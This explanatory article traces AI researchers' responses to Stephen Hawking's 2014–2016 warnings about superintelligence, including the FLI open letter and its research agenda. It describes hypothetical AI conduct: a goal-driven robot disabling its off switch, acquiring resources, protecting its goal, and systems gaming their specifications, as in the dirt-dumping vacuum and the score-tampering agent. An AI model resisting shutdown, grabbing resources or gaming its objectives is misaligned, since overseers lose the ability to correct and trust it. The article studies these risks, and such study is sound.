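# How AI researchers responded to Stephen Hawking's AI warnings, 2014 to 2016

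## What Hawking said about AI in 2014 and 2015

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, best known for his work on black holes. Between April 2014 and October 2015 he made three public statements about artificial intelligence (AI): an article with three other scientists, an interview with the BBC, and a set of written answers on the discussion site Reddit. In each he warned that machines more capable than people could end human history. Some AI researchers held it against him that he was not one himself, while others wrote or signed warnings with him. Many responded to Hawking and, in the same reply, to the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates or the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were also giving warnings, so it is important to distinguish Hawking's own words from those he shared with others.

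Hawking was worried about a kind of AI that did not exist. In 2014 researchers had built only narrow AI, which performs well at one kind of task but cannot do others. Human-level AI, which Hawking called "full artificial intelligence", would do any intellectual task a person can, and a superintelligence would far exceed human ability in practically all of them. The most prominent systems of the time were experimental self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and phone assistants such as Siri. One program had learned to play video games with no built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets or even left and right. If a newborn baby did that, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Quanta Magazine (2015), you would think it was possessed. Robots did much worse in open, messy places. When the news agency AFP asked experts about Hawking's fears, Tony Cohn, a professor of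 automated reasoning at Leeds, attributed robots' difficulties to a lack of commonsense knowledge (Ingham and Mollard, 2014, *Artificial intelligence*).

Hawking relied on narrow AI to speak. He had motor neurone disease, and a device on his glasses detected when he flexed a cheek muscle. His computer treated each flex as a mouse click. For years, according to Quartz, he had to type letter by letter. Intel and the keyboard company SwiftKey then built him a system that learned from his writing and suggested the next word.

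### The op-ed

The first statement was an article that Hawking wrote with Stuart Russell and two others, and it was only superficially a review of the film *Transcendence*, released in April 2014. In the film, an anti-AI terrorist shoots an AI professor played by Johnny Depp. Before the professor dies, his colleagues upload his mind to a quantum computer, and the resulting superintelligence threatens to take over the world. Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, described how the article came about in *Stuart J. Russell*, a chapter of Martin Ford's interview book *Architects of Intelligence*. National Public Radio had called to ask him about the film. He saw it during a stopover in Boston, found that it opened in his own department, and shrank down in his seat when the professor was shot.

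The other two were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The Huffington Post published the piece on the film's opening weekend as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). The Independent republished it on 1 May, barely altered, as *Stephen Hawking*, with a headline that named Hawking but none of his co-authors. Other outlets also put Hawking first. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* mentioned the other three only further down. As a result, much of the public saw the piece presented as Hawking's opinion, although four people wrote it, one of them a leading AI researcher.

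How much of it Hawking wrote is unknown. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström guessed at the time that Tegmark had started the project and done the writing, because an earlier text of Tegmark's closely resembled it in content and style. Russell's recollection suggests that Russell played a larger part than Häggström's guess implies.

The four began with the benefits, arguing that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They wrote that success in building AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it could also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

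They ordered those risks from short term to long term, and wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term effect depends on whether anyone can. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose and destroy targets by themselves, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation, a point they credited to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. For the long term, they argued that no law of physics prevents particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers and manipulate political leaders.

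The argument from physics establishes that such machines are possible, but not when they will arrive or how likely they are. Hawking and his three co-authors gave no date for human-level AI either, but their analogy implied one. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would reply "OK, call us when you get here", yet that was more or less how the world was treating AI. The analogy assumes that human-level AI is certain to arrive, and fairly soon, both of which a sceptic would dispute.

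They called for more research and did not ask anyone to stop building AI. They said little serious work on these questions was going on outside a handful of non-profit institutes, and they named four, including FLI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.) They had a stake in the request, because Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Moss (2014) pointed this out in a notice for the Cambridge philosophy faculty, but the biographical notes in The Independent did not mention it.

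### The intelligence explosion

In the op-ed the step from a clever machine to an uncontrollable one takes a single sentence, in which the four invoke the mathematician I. J. Good. The idea goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
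2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge, who quoted the passage in his essay *Technological Singularity*, gave it its other common name, the "technological singularity". Good was already concerned about control. He wrote that after the first such machine people would never have to invent anything again, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

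Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on step 4, and step 4 depends on the size of each improvement. If the first machine scores 100 and every redesign adds 10 per cent, the score passes 11,000 after fifty rounds. If the first redesign instead adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, the score never reaches 120. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle which pattern real machines would follow, or how long each round would take.

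When Hawking restated the argument on Reddit in 2015, he required less of the machine than Good had. He wrote that an AI would need to become better than humans at designing AI, so that it could improve itself without their help. It could still be worse than people at many other tasks. Hawking thought this could lead to an intelligence explosion, ending in machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

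### The BBC interview

On 2 December 2014 Hawking demonstrated his new speech system in London, and the BBC broadcast an interview with him by its technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones. Cellan-Jones explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he had asked about AI because SwiftKey's machine-learning experts had helped with the upgrade. Hawking replied that the existing primitive forms of AI had proved very useful. He then said, in a sentence that made headlines around the world, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

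He reasoned that such an AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Humans, he said, are limited by slow biological evolution, so they could not compete and would be superseded.

Reporters transcribed the answer slightly differently. The Register's *Hawking* (2014) has "true" instead of "full". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* opens with the alarming sentence and paraphrases his praise for existing AI several paragraphs later. The AFP wording in Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'could spell end of human race'* keeps the two together and joins them with "But I think". The BBC's version therefore made Hawking sound a little more certain, and a little less friendly to the technology, than he had been.

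Hawking spoke only for himself here, without a co-author from the field, and experts whom AFP phoned that week were responding to him in particular. But the BBC had already grouped him with others in its report, adding that he was "not alone" and quoting Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat".

### The AMA

Hawking gave his fullest account in an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA), a question-and-answer session with Reddit users that opened on 27 July 2015. By then he had also signed the 2015 open letter, FLI's call for research on making AI robust and beneficial. An AMA normally lasts a few hours, but this one had two parts because of Hawking's illness. According to the moderators' note in *Science AMA Series*, users posted questions and voted on them, Hawking selected those he felt able to answer, and the moderators posted his replies on 8 October. KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions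 on Reddit AMA* reports that more than 9,000 questions arrived within a week and that he answered 11. It names Nokia and the magazine WIRED as sponsors.

Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted six of Hawking's answers for FLI. The first was to a teacher of AI who was tired of what they called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher wrote that the software has no motives or evil morality and merely optimises a function that people gave it, and that the press made Hawking and Musk sound as if they believed in evil machines. Hawking agreed about the press and replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its goals, he wrote, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who does not hate ants but floods a valley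 with an anthill in it.

In his reply, Hawking accepted most of the teacher's description. He feared a system that ruthlessly optimises a function, once the system is powerful enough and the function slightly wrong. He and the teacher disagreed about how far such a system might one day go.

A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science asked Hawking whether he meant current systems or the distant future. Hawking said he meant the future but declined to give a date. He said AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, so people should not trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would arrive in their lifetime. He wanted research on making AI beneficial to begin at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on", because it might take decades.

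### Instrumental goals

Two questioners, one of them a biologist, said that living things strive to survive and multiply because natural selection made them so, and asked why a machine should do the same. Hawking conceded that an AI that people design can in principle have any goals. He then turned to an argument by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro about instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other goal.

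Omohundro (2007) had set out the full argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the transcript of a ten-minute talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives a short version. He used the example of a chess-playing robot because it seems so harmless. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, which for this robot is winning games of chess. The robot can't win any more games if someone switches it off, so it will act to prevent that. Extra computing power, energy and matter would help it win more games, so it will favour plans that acquire them, and nothing in its goal counts against harming other people. A change to the goal would also mean fewer wins, so the robot will protect its goal too. Self-preservation and greed therefore follow from the goal of winning at chess, even though nobody programmed them.

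Suppose the robot is expected to win 1,000 games next year if it stays on, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it has played any. Disabling the switch would then add 100 wins on average, so a system that counts only wins will disable it whenever the effort reduces its total by fewer than 100.

Omohundro borrowed an argument from economics for expecting real machines to be such consistent calculators. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such flaws to avoid the waste, and in the limit it would behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

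The argument applies only to systems that can foresee the effects of being switched off and do something about them, which no chess program of 2014 could. Omohundro also used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his conclusion is about what happens by default. Russell later described to Ford one way to counteract them, which is to build a machine that is uncertain about what people want. If someone tried to switch it off, the machine would treat this as evidence that it was doing something they disliked, and would let them. Hawking was also cautious, writing that an extremely intelligent AI would "probably" develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, and that this could cause problems for the humans whose resources it took.

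### How the three versions differ

The op-ed warned that AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks, and it called for funding research on how to do so. In the BBC interview, Hawking left out this condition. He said only that AI "could spell the end", but his explanation was firmer: the machine would take off, and people would be superseded. His answer on AI did not mention anything people might do in the meantime, and it contained no call for research. The BBC's editing does not explain the missing condition, because although the BBC cut "I think", AFP's fuller wording does not include the condition either.

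In his Reddit AMA, Hawking stated the condition more exactly, saying that people are in trouble if a machine's goals differ from theirs. The task is therefore value alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people want. He again called for research and repeated the op-ed's language about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He also changed his explanation. In the interview, he had described a contest between a fast-improving machine and a slowly evolving species. In the AMA, he told a biologist that it was a mistake to expect a designed machine to have evolved goals, and he used Omohundro's argument instead.

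He continued to phrase his warning conditionally. BBC's *Stephen Hawking* records that at the opening of a new AI research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and added, "We do not yet know which." But the researchers whom journalists telephoned in December 2014 were responding to the sentence from the interview alone. Hawking did not explain in public why a machine without malice might be dangerous until ten months later.

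## Researchers' objections in interviews and articles

Journalists collected the first replies to the BBC interview within four days. The BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". But he also expected full AI within the next few decades, and he said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. Carpenter was less pessimistic than Hawking, as the BBC reported, but he accepted more of Hawking's premises than that description implies.

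Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* describes Shanahan, an AI researcher at the college, as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook", but offers only a video in which he briefly introduces AI. In an essay for the website Edge the following month, he was neither alarmed nor dismissive. He took human-level AI seriously enough to ask whether it could suffer, and suspected that people would not find out until they met "the real thing". *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, reprints the passage. Ben Medlock of SwiftKey, who had helped to build Hawking's speech system, also took a middle position. He told the BBC that anyone working in AI should welcome the warning, but that people should take talk of imminent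 full AI "with a big pinch of salt".

Ingham and Mollard interviewed six people for AFP. The four who worked in AI or computer science all doubted Hawking. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no data to support it. Mathieu Lafourcade, in Montpellier, found it "a little apocalyptic" and pointed out that chess programs beat people without being more intelligent than them. Allan Tucker of Brunel University and Tony Cohn of Leeds thought true AI was a long way off. The two from other fields sided with Hawking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected machines to surpass biological intelligence eventually, with significant existential risks, and the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui said she had been giving the same warning for years.

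Six people are too few to establish that specialists disagreed with outsiders, although it looks that way, and a slightly different selection would have changed the pattern. Ingham and Mollard did not explain how they chose the six, and a reporter who wants a debate will look for people on both sides. Their article shows that some AI researchers rejected the warning, and why, but not how many did. Medlock is a computer scientist, and so is David Dowe, who wrote in The Conversation that he shared Hawking's concern. *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (Dowe, 2014) quotes a similar warning from 1967 by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who expected very intelligent machines to appear so suddenly that people would have no practical experience of them.

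All of these people were responding to Hawking. In the longer articles that followed, critics often responded to Musk as well. Together, the critics raised five main objections.

### Human-level AI is too far off

Cohn told AFP that full AI was many decades away at the current rate of progress and would certainly not come in his lifetime. Tucker thought the biggest barrier was motivation, because evolution has given people a will to survive that programmers would find very difficult to copy. AFP also quoted the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, who had written that people had been predicting AI within 15 to 25 years since 1956, and that none of those predictions had come true.

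Stuart Russell had answered this objection in November 2014, before the BBC interview. Computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued in *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge, that fear of an AI takeover repeats old religious ideas and distracts from the problem of controlling dangerous hardware. MIRI (2014) noted that Edge framed the discussion partly as a response to Musk and Hawking. Russell had co-written the op-ed, so he was also defending himself.

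In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Russell argued that a discovery sometimes comes within hours of an expert calling it impossible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a road in London. Russell was replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that such breakthroughs in AI might be centuries away.

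The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is near, but not that they usually are. Russell chose a case in which the sceptic was wrong, while Armstrong's history of AI includes many failed predictions by optimists. The hours in the story also cover only the time Szilard took to have the idea. He did not demonstrate the fission reaction in uranium until March 1939, more than five years later.

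Hawking had given no date, so he could agree with Cohn about the timing and still give his warning. A long wait is reassuring only if making human-level AI safe takes less time than building it. If human-level AI is 50 years away and the safety research takes 40, researchers can wait ten years before they start, but they are already late if the research takes 60.

Progress since then has been much faster than the sceptics expected. Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist and robotics researcher at Sheffield, replied to Hawking by name in January 2015. In *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, he described a proposed test of creativity in which a program might have to write a story where aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. He expected that for a long time such tests would show only how far machines still had to go. General-purpose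 models such as Anthropic's Claude can now write such stories on request, write software and prove theorems. Whether any of them is human-level AI depends on how strictly one reads "any intellectual task a person can do", so Cohn's forecast has not clearly failed. But he based it on the rate of progress in 2014, and progress has since sped up.

### Intelligence is not autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that the popular dystopian vision of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared saying that AI will start doing what it wants to saying that a calculator will start making its own calculations. His article appeared on 9 December 2014, a week after Hawking's interview, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Oren Etzioni* page. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from his university department,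 presents the article as a reply to both Musk and Hawking.

In a later lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he applied the point to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He called it a savant and a "fancy calculator" that does not know it won. He said people assume that intelligence and autonomy go together because they do in humans.

Etzioni is right that the two are different, and this is a good reply to anyone who expects a clever program to develop ambitions spontaneously. Hawking invited that reading when he told the BBC that AI would "take off on its own". But Omohundro's chess-playing robot had only a goal that people gave it and the freedom to act on it. The example also counters Tucker's objection, because nobody had to program the robot to protect itself.

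Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be relatively easy to prove that the program that learned to play Atari games could never change its goal of raising the score, because it can act only inside the game. If it could act in the physical world, it might tamper with the console that produces the score instead of playing well, and proving that it would never do so would be harder. A calculator and AlphaGo are also safe because they can do so little.

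Etzioni's distinction shows that an intelligent machine is not automatically dangerous, but much then depends on whether people give capable systems freedom to act. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), thought people could withhold it. In his Edge essay he wrote that AI systems that run experiments and design better algorithms are not dangerous until someone gives their creations autonomy and resources, and that engineers limit the resources of new systems every day. This is probably the best argument for Etzioni's side. Joscha Bach, however, predicted in the same collection that competition would force every large company and government to use generally intelligent machines. A system that needs less supervision is also worth more to its owner, which gives owners a reason to loosen the limits.

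Etzioni also wrote in 2014 that software could not pass science tests for fourth-graders (aged nine or ten). In Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he predicted that human-level intelligence would not arrive "even in 20 years" because progress was slow. He may still be right about the date, but progress has not been slow. This does not affect his point about autonomy, which did not depend on machines being weak.

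### Computers cannot reproduce the mind

Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, said Hawking was both wrong and right. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he argued that Hawking was wrong because computers will never have all the abilities of the human mind. He set out three arguments for this claim at greater length in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*.

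Bishop took the first, the Chinese Room, from the philosopher John Searle. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines carrying out a computer program by hand. He looks up Chinese characters by their shapes and passes out the ones the program tells him to. The Chinese speakers outside think they are having a conversation, but Searle understands none of it. Bishop concludes that a computer running the program would not understand it either.

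Bishop devised the second argument, "Dancing with Pixies", himself. He starts from the assumption that a robot is conscious because of the program it runs. Over a fixed period, and with a fixed input, the program goes through a series of states A, B and C. A rock also goes through a series of physical states, which we can label A, B and C. Under that labelling the rock has run the same program, so it should have had the same experience. Consciousness would then be everywhere, even in a cup of tea, and anyone who rejects that must also deny that running the program makes the robot conscious. One reply is that the rock matches the program only because of how we labelled its states, since a different input would have changed the robot's states but not the rock's.

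The third argument comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and is based on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could follow, some true statement of arithmetic cannot be proved from those rules. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can still see that the statement is true, so mathematical insight must be something other than computation. But the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and people often cannot be sure of that, especially for whatever rules govern their own thinking. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked this argument extensively.

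Even if all three arguments succeed, Hawking's warning would still stand, because it requires a machine to be competent, not conscious. The machine could cause all the harms described in the op-ed without feeling or understanding anything. Searle's thought experiment assumes such competence, since the room's answers are in perfectly good Chinese. Bishop asked why a robot that cannot form its own goals would try to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to. The reply to Etzioni also applies here: the engineer need only give the robot some other goal.

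Of the three arguments, only Penrose's implies a limit on what machines can do. Bishop inferred from all three that there would always be a "humanity gap", so that a person working with an AI would be more powerful than the AI alone. Prescott expected the same, because the best chess players at the time were teams of people and computers. He argued that a malevolent AI would have to outwit people together with "whatever loyal AI-tech" they could command. This assumes that people will have loyal AI, but Hawking worried that they might not.

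Mathematics has since severely tested what machines can do without human insight. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September.

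After the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to maintain that a lack of insight keeps machines out of creative mathematics. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Penrose never denied that a machine can find proofs inside a formal system, such as this one in Lean. The case is also consistent with Bishop's humanity gap, because a person and a machine did the work together. The proof doesn't settle whether Claude understood anything, and people do not yet understand the proof either. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

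### The danger comes from machines that are too dumb

Bishop agreed with Hawking that AI might threaten humanity, but thought the threat came from "artificial stupidity". In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. Bishop feared that armed robots might escalate a border incident in the same way.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, wrote *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) in June 2016. The paper quotes Hawking's sentence from the BBC interview and mentions similar concerns from Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bundy's main argument was that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that AI systems are brilliant at one thing and useless at everything else. He thought that people who feared superintelligence pictured intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on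 which machines were passing animals and approaching humans. Neither Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, nor AlphaGo could move the pieces on a physical board, and Watson, which had won *Jeopardy!*, could not play chess. Bundy did not rule out general AI, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

Bundy was more worried that people would see a machine beat everyone at Go, assume it must be clever in other ways, and trust it with things it could not do. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan of 1983. Its lasers would have had to fire within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, and he was among the computer scientists who warned that a false alarm might start a nuclear war. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for missiles, but people had caught the errors.

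Bundy gives a good reason to worry about incompetent machines, but not to worry only about them. He says that dumb machines threaten individuals rather than humanity, but then describes one that might have started a nuclear war. The danger from incompetent machines also overlaps with the danger from intelligent ones. If there are many kinds of intelligence, as Bundy says, a machine could be brilliant at planning but very bad at working out what people want. Russell illustrated the worry about slightly wrong goals to Quanta Magazine with Bostrom's imaginary machine, which is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them.

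He expected a "zoo" of machines, each with its own job, but by 2026 a single general-purpose model could do many of those jobs. His objection to measuring intelligence on a single scale has held up better, because a model that is excellent at mathematics may still be unreliable at something else. He also advised that a system should recognise when a task is beyond its abilities and tell its users, which is if anything more useful for a machine that people consult on many subjects.

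### Complexity would stop an intelligence explosion

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, doubted that a machine could improve itself explosively. In January 2015 he spoke to the magazine Popular Science for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, an article attacking journalists who kept quoting Musk and Hawking, though his own remarks were about superintelligence in general. He said that people who have worked in AI for 20 or 30 years know the problem of "complexity and scaling" better than newcomers. A computer that could do something in principle, with unlimited resources, may never be able to do it in practice.

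Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Twenty choices give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. If an AI made itself a thousand times faster with each redesign, it would gain about ten choices each time, which is steady progress rather than an explosion.

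Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) made the same objection in one sentence of *Rise of Concerns About AI*, replying to "prominent people" whom they did not name. (Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft, was a former president of AAAI.) They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that complexity places on learning and reasoning. But they said that nobody had explored the question in depth, and they conceded that self-design might still bring "significant jumps in competencies".

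The concession matters because machines do not need perfect solutions. Russell told Quanta that a perfectly rational chess program would play only moves that guarantee checkmate, but finding them would take far too much computation. Real programs look about a dozen moves ahead and guess the rest, yet they beat the best human players. People face the same limits and also rely on shortcuts, so a machine can overtake them by finding better ones. Dietterich's own Edge essay lists finding ways to "side-step" these limits as one step towards an intelligence explosion, which he said "we cannot rule out". Complexity does limit intelligence, but nobody has shown that the limit is near the human level.

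Selman also thought it "much less clear" that computers would become great programmers or great mathematicians, and he suspected there might be fundamental barriers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against both doubts, because it is new mathematics written as a computer program. Williams thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

There is now some evidence about self-improvement as well. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the acceleration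 to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

Selman's argument looks weaker than it did in 2015, because METR has not seen the diminishing returns that would be expected if complexity were already holding back self-improvement. But it is impossible to tell from one doubling of speed whether the next will be as large. Anthropic's researchers are also still involved, whereas Hawking imagined an AI that could improve itself without human help.

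## Endorsements, the 2015 open letter and the AAAI presidents' response

Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher among the op-ed's four authors, and he had been asking for twenty years what would happen if his field succeeded. The 1994 edition of his textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He told Quanta Magazine that he wrote it because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the question very much.

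Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the short argument from his website. He wrote that AI is likely to succeed and that unconstrained success would bring huge risks and huge benefits, so researchers should ask what they can do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks. He compared AI to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field.

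A sceptic can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because the conclusion also assumes that work done now would be useful for machines nobody yet knows how to build. Russell knew this was a difficulty. Seven weeks before the op-ed, he spoke to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was investigating the risks of AI. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and he suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to create one.

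Russell also explained why his colleagues said so little. They associated the subject with science fiction, they were busy with their own projects, and some took any talk of risk as an attack on the field by people who feared technology. He thought this last group had misjudged their own interests, because society would tolerate advanced AI only if it looked safe, as with nuclear power.

Slate Star Codex quotes him as finding that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". He didn't name them or say how many there were, and people may be more agreeable when talking to an advocate than to a journalist. But in January 2015 many senior researchers signed a public statement that he had drafted.

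### The Puerto Rico meeting

The statement came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They included Russell, Selman, Horvitz, Shanahan, and the three founders of DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Popular Science put attendance at roughly 70, while FLI put it at about 80 in its review of the year.

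The organisers kept the press out so that people would speak candidly, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. They expected disagreement. Tegmark told the New Yorker that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*).

Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who helped fund the meeting, spoke at a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". In another talk, Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards), said there was "certainly a significant chance" of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes. He added that such machines "will not be under our control". Sutton's view was close to what Hawking had told the BBC a month earlier. Hawking does not appear on the programme or in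 the group photograph.

### What the letter asked for

FLI published the open letter on 12 January 2015. Its strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls". The signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and added that AI systems "must do what we want them to do".

Hawking had said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or even human-level AI, so a researcher who thought Hawking was completely wrong could sign it. Russell reused the op-ed's sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence almost word for word, but left out its warning that success might be the last event in human history.

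The more contentious ideas were in the research agenda that went with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that the specification is what people actually want. If a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again. It would meet its specification perfectly.
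- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means being able to correct the system once it is running, in case the designers got something wrong.

Each problem has a short-term and a long-term version. For the long term, the three drew on Omohundro's argument that a machine with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, and proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. They also suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people value by watching them. Russell gave Quanta the example of a household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, grind up some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

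To justify working on such distant problems, they compared the research to home insurance. If a house worth £300,000 has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down this year, the owner loses £100 on average, so it is sensible to pay about that much for insurance even though there will probably be no fire. The comparison explains why someone who doubted that human-level AI was near might still support some research. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because insurers know how often houses burn down and pay when one does, while nobody knew the odds of dangerous AI or whether the research would reduce them.

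### What a signature meant

AI Magazine, which published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Russell was first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman. The DeepMind founders were sixth to eighth. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, was eleventh, followed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had pioneered deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) with LeCun. Etzioni was fifteenth, Musk 37th and Hawking 46th. The leading researchers were therefore not following Hawking's signature, although they may have known that he was one of FLI's advisers.

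LeCun and Etzioni were surprising signatories. LeCun was one of the sceptics journalists quoted most often, as Slate Star Codex complained, and Etzioni had published his reply to Musk and Hawking only a month before. But Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who, like Etzioni, thought the press was maligning their field.

Etzioni signed the open letter without changing his mind. Later in 2015 he told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like true AI within five to ten years, and said, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." By signing, he agreed that research on robust and beneficial AI was important and timely, but he did not commit to any date or probability, or to changing his own work. The total of nearly 7,000 signatures by the end of the year is also hard to interpret, because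 the signatories included artists, film-makers and students.

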